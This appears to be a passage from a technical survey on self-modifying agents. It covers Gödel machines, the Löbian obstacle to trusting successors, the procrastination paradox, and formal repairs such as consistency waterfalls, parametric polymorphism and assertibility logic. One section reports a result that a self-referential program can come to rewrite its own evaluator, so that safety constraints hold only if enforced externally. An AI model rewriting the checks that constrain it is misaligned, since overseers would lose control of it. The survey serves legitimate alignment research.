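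Another of his examples, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, looks harder than he suggests. He thinks it may be easy to prove that the speedup is worth the few resources needed to make the change. But if the benefit comes from finding later switches sooner, the machine has to count those switches as gains, which again requires it to trust what A will prove.

### Implementation and a claim of equivalence

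Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which useful theorems a builder should add as axioms so that the first proof searcher need not derive them from scratch. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that practical self-improving systems have since dropped the proof requirement and rely on statistical estimates or benchmark scores. This includes systems that borrow the Gödel machine's name, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

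In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues claim that their own scheme, with two components replaced, is equivalent to the original Gödel machine. The scheme is a program that simulates its own source code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and outputs a modified version of itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, guarantees that such programs exist. The new evaluator accepts a rewrite only if the simulation contains a valid proof of a target theorem that has not yet expired, and Schmidhuber's proof searcher replaces the component that proposes changes. Zhang and colleagues then prove that every Gödel machine has a counterpart of this kind, and vice versa. The two start from the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order, and treat the environment in the same way between rewrites. The optimality theorem therefore applies to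 the modified scheme too.

After these replacements, the two systems accept rewrites under the same condition by definition, so the result is unsurprising. It covers only the modified scheme and does not concern existing language models, in which Zhang and colleagues find only what they call "quasi-introspection". Their definition of equivalence also leaves out running time, although simulating a program usually takes longer than running it, and a Gödel machine's utility function can take the extra time into account.

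Zhang and colleagues describe the axiom system and the utility function as "externally supplied", and the rewards also come from outside. The program can read its own code, but it cannot learn from that how the environment behaves or how reliable an agent like B is. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a program of this kind can in principle come to rewrite any part of itself, including its evaluator. They conclude that only something outside the program, such as the hardware or an institution, can enforce a safety constraint unconditionally.

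## Agents that act only on proof, and the Löbian obstacle

For a Gödel machine, Löb's theorem causes trouble only when the value of a rewrite depends on later switches that the machine has not yet found. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, studied a simpler agent whose goal is a single statement. It takes an action only after proving that the action makes the statement true. This agent runs into the problem as soon as it considers building another agent that works the same way.

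The abstract of the draft released by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described "tiling" agents as those whose decision systems approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals. The pattern then repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles across a floor. A near copy is a natural first test because the present agent already relies on the same program, which should make the copy the easiest successor to approve.

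### The action criterion

Let T be the theory in which the agent reasons, and let G be the sentence stating that the goal comes about. For each action, let b be the sentence stating that the agent takes it. The action criterion is:

take action b only if T proves b → G

For instance, the goal might be that a combination lock opens. If T contains a description of the lock, the agent can look for a proof that entering a certain number opens it. The criterion involves no probabilities or degrees of success, and it does not determine which action to take if several pass. An agent that finds no proof does nothing, which the full model allows by also accepting an action that changes nothing of importance. To keep the formulas short, let G cover that case too.

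Building a successor is an action like any other. Call it S. The criterion becomes:

take action S only if T proves S → G

Suppose that the successor will use the same theory, goal and criterion. By reading its program, the present agent can prove that the successor never acts without a proof. With □ again meaning "T proves", and b now describing an action of the successor's:

T proves: S → for every b, if the successor takes action b, then □(b → G)

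This line respects Vinge's principle, because b appears only inside "for every b".

### The derivation

To authorise the successor, the present agent has to get from that line to G. The natural argument goes like this:

1. Suppose the present agent builds the successor.
2. The successor then takes some action b. (If it takes none, nothing changes, and G covers that case.)
3. The successor takes b only after proving b → G in T, so □(b → G).
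4. Therefore b → G.
5. From lines 2 and 4, G.

The gap is between lines 3 and 4. Line 3 states that a proof of b → G exists, while line 4 states that b → G is true. Someone who relies on T would hardly notice the difference, but the present agent may use only what T proves. It therefore needs T to prove

□(b → G) → (b → G)

for every action b that the successor might take. Each of these sentences is an instance of the soundness schema for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves such an instance only if it also proves b → G by itself. The argument therefore succeeds only if T already proves that every action open to the successor achieves the goal. In that case the successor has no need to look for proofs, since it could choose at random and still succeed.

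Adding the missing soundness schema for T to T as axioms does not help, because this produces a stronger theory, and a successor that uses the stronger theory raises the same problem. Fallenstein and Soares note that one can also construct a theory that contains its own soundness schema. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem such a theory is inconsistent, so it proves everything, including that every action achieves the goal.

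The present agent can still use a proof it has seen. If the successor had already found its proof of b → G, the present agent could check it line by line and conclude b → G directly. The obstacle concerns proofs that the successor will find only after it takes over. The present agent could insist on checking each of these as it arrives, but then it would never hand over control.

### The two doors

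In the two-door example, suppose the goal is a payoff of at least 60. The present agent can achieve this by taking the 60, or it can hand over to B, which in this version can also take the 60. B searches for a proof in T that one of the doors pays at least 60. If it finds one, it opens that door; otherwise it takes the 60.

Write L for "the left door pays at least 60" and R for the same statement about the right door. T includes the rules of the game, so it proves that L and R are not both true. The present agent now tries to prove that handing over achieves the goal:

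1. From B's program, T proves that B opens the left door only if □L, opens the right door only if □R, and otherwise takes the 60.
2. If B takes the 60, the goal is achieved.
3. If B opens the left door, then □L. To conclude that the payoff is at least 60, the present agent needs □L → L.
4. If B opens the right door, it needs □R → R for the same reason.
5. If T proved both of these, then by Löb's theorem it would prove both L and R, which only an inconsistent T can do.

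If T is consistent, at least one of the two conditionals is unprovable in T, so the argument fails and the present agent takes the 60. But if T is sound, handing over would have brought at least 60, and possibly 100.

The present agent cannot get round this just by solving part of the puzzle itself. Suppose it has already proved L, so that □L → L is no longer a problem. T then also proves that R is false, and the only remaining danger is that B finds a proof of R and opens the wrong door. To rule this out, T would have to prove that it does not prove R. Since T proves that R is false, a proof of R would make T inconsistent, so the present agent would in effect have to prove T consistent, which it cannot do. It could still trace B's search step by step and see that B finds the proof of L first, but then it would be predicting B's action.

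B could be the present agent itself tomorrow, running the same program after another day of computing. The agent can then take the 60 today or leave the decision to its later self, which will take the 60 or something it has proved to be at least as good. The obstacle applies here too, because the agent cannot prove in T that its own next decision will achieve the goal.

### The same obstacle with a fallback policy

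The criterion of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff makes no difference between a payoff of 60 and a payoff of 100 when the goal is "at least 60". Fallenstein and Soares use a design that compares expected utilities instead. It has three parts:

- a fallback policy, which gives a default action for every observation, such as doing nothing;
- a suggester, which may be clever but which nobody has to trust, and which proposes a different action together with a proof;
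- a verifier, which checks the proof and lets the proposed action through only if the proof is valid.

If the observation is o and the fallback action is f, a proposal a needs a proof in T of

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f)

where EU is the expected utility of an action after an observation. When there is no valid proof, the agent does f.

The designers of such an agent know that it either takes the fallback action or takes one that T proves is at least as good. Since they believe that what T proves is true, they conclude that the agent never does worse than its fallback policy. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to justify a successor of the same design in the same way. But the argument relies on the designers' belief that what T proves is true, so to repeat it within T, the agent needs the soundness schema again.

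By Löb's theorem, if T proved the required instances for a successor that also uses T, it would prove that every action the successor could take, after every observation, is at least as good as the successor's fallback action. The fallback policy would then be the worst possible policy, which is an undesirable result for T to prove if the fallback was chosen as a safe default.

Fallenstein and Soares think that similar difficulties will appear in frameworks that don't use formal proofs. They accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect self-improving systems to use some form of it to reach very high confidence about a later version's source code.

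The procrastination paradox supports this second point. An agent's goal is that someone presses a certain button at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, which means facing the same choice at the next step with the same program. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the goal will be achieved either way, so waiting is fine. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

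If T contains its own soundness schema, the agent can turn this reasoning into a formal proof, which shows one danger of assuming the schema. If T is ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, the proof fails, so an agent whose fallback is to press the button presses it. Here the Löbian obstacle blocks a bad argument, and a repair that only gave agents more trust in their successors might allow that argument again.

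The paradox shows that too much trust in a successor's reasoning can be harmful whether or not the reasoning consists of formal proofs, but it does not show that the obstacle itself extends beyond proofs. According to Demski and colleagues, Armstrong observed that probabilistic reasoners escape the obstacle but did not show that they tile. So in 2013 it was still open whether the obstacle applies to probabilistic reasoners and whether such reasoners tile. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered only what their abstract calls a "very crude extension" to expected utility.

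### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest escape is to give the successor a weaker theory than the present agent's. Fallenstein and Soares, following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, start with ZFC and call it T₀. They get T₁ by adding the soundness schema for T₀, then T₂ by adding the soundness schema for T₁, and so on:

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ plus "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ", for every φ

(In the version they use, φ may contain a variable that ranges over the natural numbers, so that a single axiom can cover all the successor's possible actions.)

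Each theory proves the soundness of the one before it, but not its own. All of them can be shown to be consistent by assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a very large kind of infinite number, exists. Logicians usually make the same assumption to prove that ZFC is consistent.

Suppose now that the present agent reasons in T₁, while B opens a door only if it finds a proof in T₀. T₁ proves from B's program that B opens the left door only if T₀ proves L. T₁ also contains the axiom "if T₀ proves L, then L", and the corresponding axiom for R. The present agent can therefore prove that handing over to B achieves the goal. Löb's theorem does not apply, because B's proofs are in T₀, while the present agent reasons in T₁.

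But B reasons in T₀, so although it can open a door or take the 60, it can't use the same argument to hand over to a third agent that also acts on proofs in T₀. The chain ends after one handover. An agent that starts with T₇ can build a successor that uses T₆, which can build one that uses T₅, and so on down to T₀, for a total of seven handovers. The T₇ agent doesn't have to examine the whole chain in advance, because the T₆ agent will build its own successor only after proving in T₆ that doing so achieves the goal, and the T₇ agent already accepts what T₆ proves.

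An agent that starts with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ can have a million generations of successors, enough for a million years if it rebuilds itself once a year. However, Fallenstein and Soares treat keeping one's program as a choice like any other, so the agent's later self also counts as a successor. If the agent decides once a second and must justify each later self by this argument, it will run out of theories in less than twelve days.

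An infinite starting point does not solve the problem either. Let Tω be the theory that contains all the axioms of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. It proves that each of the numbered theories is sound, but not that Tω itself is. An agent using Tω must therefore choose some Tₙ for its successor, and although n can be as large as the agent likes, only finitely many handovers can follow. The sequence can be extended past Tω using infinite ordinals, which number the positions after all the finite ones. But every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain of trusted successors still ends after finitely many handovers.

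Successors also lose mathematical ability. A standard illustration is the hydra game, in which a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut. The player always wins eventually, whatever program chooses the heads. Peano arithmetic proves this for each particular height of hydra, but not for all heights at once. Adding Peano arithmetic's own soundness schema makes the general result provable. An agent using this stronger theory can therefore prove the result for all heights, while a successor using plain Peano arithmetic cannot.

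How much this weakening matters depends on the task. A successor that runs a thousand times faster could find many more useful proofs in a slightly weaker theory than its predecessor found in the stronger one. But the present agent usually wants a successor that reasons better than it does, and each successor in the chain must accept fewer principles of reasoning than the agent before it. Fallenstein and Soares describe the scheme as not particularly satisfactory, and regard it mainly as something that might lead to better ones.

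### What the present agent still has to prove

Even when the successor's theory is weak enough, the present agent has more to prove than that the theory is sound. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, works out the conditions for an agent that lives in a causal graph, a network in which each node's value depends on the nodes that feed into it. A successor in this setting is a later node that the present agent can program. If the present agent reasons in T and the successor's verifier checks proofs in T′, it is enough for T to prove four things:

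1. Whatever the successor does, it is either following its fallback policy or taking an action that T′ proves to be at least as good.
2. The successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the present agent's own fallback action.
3. T′ is sound, in the sense of the soundness schema.
4. If the present agent takes the action that installs the successor, the later node really will run the successor's program.

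From these conditions, T proves that installing the successor is at least as good as the present agent's fallback. The successor may have a quite different internal design, as long as the first condition holds. Only the third condition runs into the Löbian obstacle. Soares makes the conditions on the environment simpler and easier to check, but this does not help an agent that wants its successor to use T as well.

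The fourth condition is very demanding, since a hardware fault or another agent might interfere with the installation. Soares therefore shows that the present agent can do without certainty if it proves a stronger version of the second condition:

P(fails) × E(u | fails) + P(succeeds) × E(u | successor uses its fallback) ≥ E(u | present agent uses its fallback)

Here "fails" and "succeeds" refer to the installation. In the door example, both fallbacks are worth 60. Suppose the installation fails with probability 0.02 and a failure yields nothing. The left-hand side is then 0.98 × 60 = 58.8, which is less than 60, so the condition does not hold. It would hold if B had a fallback worth 62, because 0.98 × 62 = 60.76. The possible payoff of 100 does not enter the calculation, because the argument relies only on what the successor's fallback would achieve. A small risk in the handover can therefore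 block a successor that would almost certainly have done much better.

Soares gives Botworld as an environment in which an agent could prove the conditions about its surroundings. Botworld is a grid of squares on which robots with programmable processors can build other robots. Its rules are exact, and an agent that knows them well enough can work out that a robot it programs will run the program. The conditions can therefore be met in a world with known rules, but few real environments have rules like these.

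Under the proof-based scheme, the present agent assesses the successor's decision rule by proving that every action the rule permits will achieve G, or will do at least as well as the fallback. It does not have to predict the successor's actions or estimate how well the successor will do. Fallenstein and Soares assume only that the agent has a definition of EU which it can use in proofs, and the agent never needs to calculate EU for a particular action.

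Such a proof needs a formal goal and a formal model of the environment. "A payoff of at least 60" is easy to express as a sentence of T, but most of what people want from a machine is not. The model of the environment enters T as further axioms, so whether T is sound depends partly on facts about the world. If T contains the false axiom that the payoff is behind the left door whenever the light above it is on, B may open that door because of a valid proof and find nothing. A present agent that accepts B's theory as sound accepts this axiom too, so the proof that authorises B will also be valid but mistaken.

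The scheme also cannot use evidence about B that falls short of proof. With suitable axioms, a Gödel machine could hand over to B because B had chosen correctly in 18 of 20 earlier cases. But under the action criterion, the present agent must refuse, because that record does not prove that B's next choice will succeed.

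## Ways round the Löbian obstacle

With a descending chain of theories, agents can trust their successors, but only for finitely many handovers. The repairs below try to remove that limit. Because Löb's theorem rules out the full soundness schema for the agent's own theory, each repair must use something weaker, and each has a different drawback as a result.

### A series of theories without an end

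The obvious extension is to make the chain endless, with every theory accepting the next. The numbering now runs forwards, so the first agent reasons in T₀, its successor in T₁, and so on.

Tₙ = Peano arithmetic plus "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ", for every φ

This looks circular, because each theory's definition mentions the next theory. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* writes up a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one series of theories fits such a definition. But every theory in the series is inconsistent. Let I be the sentence "for every n, Tₙ is inconsistent".

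1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves I. Every Tₙ contains Peano arithmetic, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
2. Every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, since this is one instance of the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁.
3. So every Tₙ is inconsistent, which is what I states.
4. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves "if Peano arithmetic proves I, then I". By Löb's theorem it proves I, and since Peano arithmetic is sound, I is true.

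The tiling paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff contains a way to block step 2, known as Marcello's waterfall after Marcello Herreshoff. It attaches a condition ψ(n) to the new axioms:

Tₙ = Peano arithmetic plus "if ψ(n), then (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ)", for every φ

Here ψ(n) is the statement that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is provable in Peano arithmetic for any particular n, by decoding n and checking it. Tₙ therefore proves ψ(n) and with it the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. It therefore cannot establish step 2 for every n, and the argument for inconsistency fails.

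The resulting theories are consistent, and an agent that uses T₀ can start a chain of handovers that never has to stop. But the theories are unsound, since T₀ proves that some number encodes a contradiction in ZFC. It proves this because, if ψ(n) held for every n, the condition would make no difference and the series would be inconsistent again.

### The procrastination paradox

The agent that never presses its button, because it always expects a later self to press it, shows why no choice of ψ could have made these theories sound. Let Aₙ be the agent at step n, which reasons in Tₙ. It waits if it finds a proof in Tₙ that the button will eventually be pressed if it waits, and otherwise it presses the button. If A₁ waits, it has found a proof in T₁ that its waiting leads to a press. T₀ contains the soundness schema for T₁, so A₀ can prove that the button will be pressed whether A₁ presses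 it or waits. A₀ therefore waits.

Every later agent finds the corresponding proof in its own theory, and no agent ever presses the button. Each theory has therefore proved something false. The same argument applies to any endless series in which each theory proves the full soundness schema of the next, so no such series can be sound.

The paradox depends on the goal having no deadline. If the agents have a hundred steps, the last one cannot prove that waiting will help, so it presses the button. The earlier agents were therefore right to rely on it. Goals such as "nothing ever goes wrong" are also unaffected, because a failure would have to happen at some definite step. But the fault the paradox exposes in the waterfall remains even when the task has a deadline. An agent that reasons in T₀ still accepts a proof that ZFC is inconsistent, and may act on it.

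### Fallenstein's series

A weaker form of trust is enough to avoid the fault. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a series devised with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. It keeps the condition ψ(n), but each theory vouches only for the consistency of the next:

Tₙ = Peano arithmetic plus "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

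Each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, again by checking the single number n. To see why the theories are consistent, suppose that ZFC is inconsistent and that 3 is the first number to encode a contradiction. Then ψ(3) is false, so the extra axiom of T₃ has no effect and T₃ proves exactly what Peano arithmetic proves. T₂ is then equivalent to Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, T₁ adds the consistency of T₂, and T₀ adds the consistency of T₁. ZFC proves that all theories built in this way are consistent.

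The same reasoning works for any number in place of 3, so ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction in T₀ and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent ZFC can do that, so T₀ is consistent if ZFC is. The later theories must then be consistent too, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent and that it is not. The one axiom that each theory adds to Peano arithmetic is therefore true, so the theories are sound.

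In effect, Peano arithmetic cannot rule out that the series is an ordinary descending chain that stops at the first contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the chain never stops.

In the two-door example, it is enough for the present agent to prove that B's theory is consistent. Suppose the present agent reasons in T₀ and B in T₁, and let L again state that the left door pays at least 60. A long but finite computation settles whether L is true. If L were false, the computation would give a proof of this in T₁, so T₁ would be inconsistent if it also proved L. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, so it also proves "if T₁ proves L, then L". The same argument works for the right door. The present agent can therefore authorise B, and B can authorise another agent that reasons in T₂.

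This works for every statement that a single checkable counterexample would refute, which logicians call a Π₁ statement. Goldbach's conjecture is one. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world", if a bounded computation can check whether the world still exists at a given time. "Somebody presses the button at some time" is not a Π₁ statement, since no finite observation refutes it. T₀ gives no general reason to believe T₁ about such statements, so the argument for procrastination fails, but so does any good argument for trusting a successor with an open-ended task. In the forum post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, Abram Demski calls this approach the "consistency waterfall" and counts it among the repairs that avoid the paradox.

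Each theory in the series still proves slightly less than the one before, because Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove its own consistency. But the loss is much smaller than in the earlier chain. Logicians measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, which never rises along this series. Ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, so at some point the ordinal stops falling, and all later successors have the same strength by this measure. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the series has the strength of Peano arithmetic, but had not checked this.

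An agent has little room to require more than consistency of its successor's theory. A theory is 2-consistent, roughly, if it proves no false statement of the form "there is an x such that for every y, …" about a checkable property of x and y. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, start from the fact that no program can list an endless series of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent. They then study series too complicated for a program to list, but such a series would not help an agent that has to install the next theory.

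### Trust up to an unspecified level

Fallenstein's other repair, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use exactly the same theory. It adds a symbol κ to the language of a sound theory T. The symbol stands for some natural number, but the theory does not determine which one. The extended theory Tκ has these additional axioms:

if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1), for every φ

So a proof in Tκ counts as reliable one level down. The new axioms are harmless because, by induction, they are true whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, they are trivially true because their condition, κ > 0, is false. If all of Tκ's axioms are true when κ is n, then everything Tκ proves is also true when κ is n. The new axioms require exactly this when κ is n + 1, so they are true for n + 1 as well.

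Löb's theorem needs an unconditional proof of "if Tκ proves φ, then φ". For a statement φ that doesn't mention κ, Tκ proves this only under the assumption that κ > 0. It can't remove that assumption, because everything it proves is also true when κ is 0.

To use the theory, an agent must state its goal in terms of κ. Suppose it acts only if it has proved that nothing will go wrong in the next κ steps, and it is considering building a successor with the same theory and rule.

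1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to show.
2. If κ is above 0, the present agent first checks that nothing goes wrong during the handover itself, which takes one step.
3. The successor will act only on a proof that nothing goes wrong in the κ steps after that. By the new axiom, nothing goes wrong in the first κ − 1 of them.
4. One step and κ − 1 steps make κ steps, so the successor passes.

The designers know that Tκ's theorems hold for every value of κ, so they can conclude that nothing will go wrong at any future step, but the agent itself cannot draw this conclusion.

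Procrastination fails here for the same reason. An agent with the button cannot prove "if I wait, somebody will press it within κ steps", because when κ is 0 there are no steps left in which to press it. The scheme's weakness is that nobody has said what κ is supposed to represent. An agent that wants the world to survive presumably does not have the goal that it survive for κ years, and it is hard to see what believing Tκ would mean for any agent other than a theorem prover in a thought experiment.

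### Acting on what is assertible

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Nik Weaver changes what counts as permission to act rather than changing the successor's theory.

Suppose a machine may open the left door once it has verified L. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory T, and the assistant reports that it has proved L. The machine still has to check the whole proof itself, although it knows how the check will turn out. An easy fix is to let the machine also open the door once it has verified □L, the statement that T proves L. But this doesn't cover every case. The machine might prove "L or □L" without being able to prove either half. Or it might prove that it could prove some statement φ(n) for each number n, but be unable to prove that φ(n) holds for all n.

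Weaver also rules out the cruder fix of deleting every □ from a theorem and acting on what remains. Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent". Without its references to provability, this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

His solution is a new predicate, written As(φ) here, which states that φ is *assertible*, meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. The axioms include:

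- φ → As(φ), which Weaver calls capture;
- if As(φ → χ) and As(φ), then As(χ);
- As(φ or χ) exactly when As(φ) or As(χ), with a similar rule for "for all n".

A further axiom states that the system's main axioms are all assertible. From this, the system proves, by going through a proof line by line, that everything it proves is assertible. It proves □φ → As(φ) where an ordinary theory would need □φ → φ.

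If As(L) gives permission to open the left door, the awkward cases are easy to handle. Given "L or □L", As(L) follows from L by capture and from □L by the result just stated. If the machine could prove φ(n) for each n, then each φ(n) is assertible, and so is the statement that φ(n) holds for all n.

The system avoids Löb's theorem because it has no rule that leads from As(φ) back to φ. Such a rule would make the system inconsistent. Let λ be the sentence "λ is not assertible". If λ holds, it is not assertible, but by capture it is, so λ is false. With As(λ) → λ, it would follow that λ is not assertible, which is what λ states, so λ would also be true. For similar reasons, Weaver gives up the law of excluded middle, "φ or not φ", for sentences that contain As.

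He proves that if the original theory is sound, the new system never proves As(φ) for a false statement φ of arithmetic, however many times As is repeated in front of φ. Acting on assertibility is therefore as safe as acting on proof, at least when arithmetic can express the goal. The theorem also protects against procrastination. In a world that arithmetic can describe, if nobody ever presses the button, then "somebody presses it" is a false statement of arithmetic, so no agent could have proved it assertible.

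The drawback appears over several generations. If B may act on a proof of As(L), the present agent learns only that As(L) is assertible, written As(As(L)). It has no rule for removing the extra layer, so its own permission must cover two layers, and the previous agent's must cover three. Weaver's theorem makes each of these permissions safe, but somebody still has to grant them.

### Logics of belief without Löb's theorem

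The other repairs start from provability in a formal theory. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, starts from the standard logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. He finds that Löb's theorem follows in any of them under four conditions:

1. The agent can consider sentences that refer to its own beliefs about them.
2. If it believes φ → χ and believes φ, it believes χ.
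3. If it believes φ, it believes that it believes φ.
4. It believes every theorem of the logic.

The most common logic of belief meets the last three conditions, and Ahrenbach argues that any agent that reasons as people do meets the first. But the logic also has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction, so "if the agent believes ⊥, then ⊥" is a theorem. The agent believes this theorem by the fourth condition, and by Löb's theorem it then believes ⊥, which the axiom forbids. The problem is worse in the standard logic of knowledge, which has the axiom "if the agent knows φ, then φ", so the agent knows every sentence.

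Ahrenbach proposes two logics, Reasonable and Supported Löb-Safe Epistemic Doxastic logic, that combine knowledge and belief without this result. He keeps the principle that knowledge implies truth, and every normal logic of this type includes the second and fourth conditions, so the third is the natural one to weaken. That is plausible for people, who can believe something without noticing, but harder to apply to the agents in the tiling problem. When a program proves φ in Peano arithmetic, Peano arithmetic proves that it did so, because checking a finished proof is routine arithmetic. A designer therefore cannot drop the third condition by describing the program in another logic.

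### A program that accepts only successors that lose no sooner

The forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* uses a toy problem to show how far one can get without new theory. A program X is either offered chocolate, which it ought to accept, or given the source code of another program Y and asked whether to accept Y as its successor. X is a winner if it accepts the chocolate, every successor it accepts does the same, every successor that they accept does too, and so on. Otherwise it is a loser. To keep computing limits out of the problem, X can consult an oracle that reports whether Peano arithmetic proves a given sentence.

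A program can win by always taking the chocolate and refusing every successor. It can also win by accepting only exact copies of itself, but then it rejects a successor that differs by a single comment in the code. The natural proposal is to accept a successor Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y is a winner. A program that does this also wins, but it rejects itself because of the Löbian obstacle.

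Under a comparison test, X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". This test makes X accept every program it sees. Call the quoted sentence C. If Peano arithmetic proves C, then X accepts Y, and by the definition of a winner, X can be a winner only if Y is, so C is true. This argument can be formalised in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if Peano arithmetic proves C, then C". By Löb's theorem, it proves C, whatever Y is, so X accepts Y.

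The version that works counts the steps to a loss. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate. It loses in two steps if it accepts a successor that refuses chocolate, in three if it accepts a successor that accepts one that refuses it, and so on. X always takes the chocolate, and accepts Y if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. More exactly, Peano arithmetic must prove

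for every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, then Y cannot lose within n steps

That X never loses follows by induction:

1. X cannot lose within one step, because its code makes it accept the chocolate.
2. Suppose that X cannot lose within n steps, and let Y be any successor that X accepts.
3. Peano arithmetic proves the sentence above for this Y, since X accepts nothing else.
4. **Peano arithmetic is sound, so the sentence is true.**
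5. By lines 2 and 4, Y cannot lose within n steps.
6. This holds for every successor X accepts. Since X also takes the chocolate, X cannot lose within n + 1 steps.

The argument needs the soundness of Peano arithmetic only at line 4, but it needs it there for every n. The person analysing X makes this assumption. X does not use it, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. Peano arithmetic cannot even prove that X will not lose within two steps. That claim implies that X will reject a program that plainly refuses chocolate, and so that Peano arithmetic does not prove a certain false sentence that it can refute. If Peano arithmetic proved the claim, it would therefore prove its own consistency.

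X accepts itself, because "if X cannot lose within n steps, then X cannot lose within n steps" is trivially true. It also accepts many variants of its own code and every program that Peano arithmetic proves to be a winner.

The test counts each handover as one step, whatever the computing time. This answers a reader's objection that a program Y could run X to the end and then refuse the chocolate, so that it always took longer than X and passed the test despite losing. Y loses in one step, so X rejects it. Another reader, Wei, suggested accepting Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. This also works if Peano arithmetic is sound, since every program further down the chain is then one that X would have accepted directly. However, the step-counting program accepts at least one program that Wei's rejects.

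The test measures a successor against X. If X had a flaw that made it lose in three steps, a successor that lost in three steps would pass. The designers therefore have to get the first program right, and the test then prevents successors from being worse.

### Proving that a proof will exist

In 2025 James Payor returned to the chocolate problem and found another change to the test that lets a program accept itself. A program is good if every chain of accepted successors starting with it keeps accepting the chocolate. A program that accepts Y whenever □good(Y) cannot prove itself good, because it would need to prove □good(Y) → good(Y) for every Y, including one that refuses the chocolate.

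Payor's replacement asks for less. A program X is good in the new sense, written good*(X), if

X accepts the chocolate, and □good*(Y) for every Y that X accepts

The definition refers to itself only inside □, and a standard construction makes such definitions legitimate. Let X accept Y exactly when □good*(Y). To accept itself, X needs a proof that it takes the chocolate and a proof that □good*(Y) holds for every Y it accepts. The first proof is easy, and the second is trivial because □good*(Y) is X's condition for accepting Y.

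The present program now proves that whenever a successor appears, a proof of that successor's safety will exist at that time, rather than proving in advance that all its successors will be safe. As in the step-counting argument, someone outside the system has to assume soundness, meaning that what the system proves is true. If X is good in the new sense, there is a proof of good*(Y) for its successor Y. By soundness, Y is then also good in the new sense, and the same argument applies to Y's successors.

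Payor shows that a proof of good(Y) always yields a proof of good*(Y), so his program accepts everything the original did. But it rejects a program that accepts Y when there is a proof that *a proof of* good*(Y) exists, because accepting that program would require a step from □□good*(Y) to □good*(Y). Anyone who relies on the theory should find such a program acceptable. Payor calls the result brittle. The method works because the successor's test happens to have the same form as the definition of goodness. He also notes that the idea had appeared some thirteen years earlier.

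### The link to the goal, and Demski's change of course

In the chocolate problem, the goal is a fact about what programs output, so the present agent can almost settle whether a program meets it by reading the code. In other problems, the agent has to connect the successor's rule to something in the world. In the two-door example, Fallenstein's series, parametric polymorphism and Weaver's predicate all still need a correct formal description of the doors, as the original scheme did. None of them lets the agent use B's record of 18 correct choices out of 20.

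Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach, partly for this kind of reason. He thinks agents are better described as maximising expected value than as proving a safety condition for each action. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, show that they tile under the most reasonable assumptions possible, and then examine what happens if those assumptions are not exactly true. He also thinks that probabilistic tiling results can be strong enough, and that their solutions look less suspicious than the Löbian ones. The unexplained κ and the condition about contradictions in ZFC make it easy to see why. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, though he hopes to replace Löb's theorem there with a related result called Payor's Lemma.

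Payor agrees that a realistic chain of trust would probably require only a high probability of safety. But he replies that the probabilities must themselves be justified, by giving a reason to believe that a given distribution is sensible about the safety questions that matter. He suspects that logic can achieve whatever probabilistic reasoning can, once some missing pieces are found. So far that is a hope, whereas Demski has theorems, though these also rely on strong assumptions.

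Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* offers a more practical defence, arguing that progress in software verification and large language models makes programs that inspect and modify themselves worth reconsidering. If every modification has to carry a proof, one can prove properties of the whole system even though its code changes while it runs. This is close to what Demski asks for, and it need not meet the Löbian obstacle. If the proof checker stays fixed and the designers vouch for its soundness, as the analyst does for Peano arithmetic in the chocolate problem, the system never has to prove that its own proofs are reliable, though the obstacle returns if the system is to replace the checker.

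## Probabilistic trust in one's own and others' beliefs

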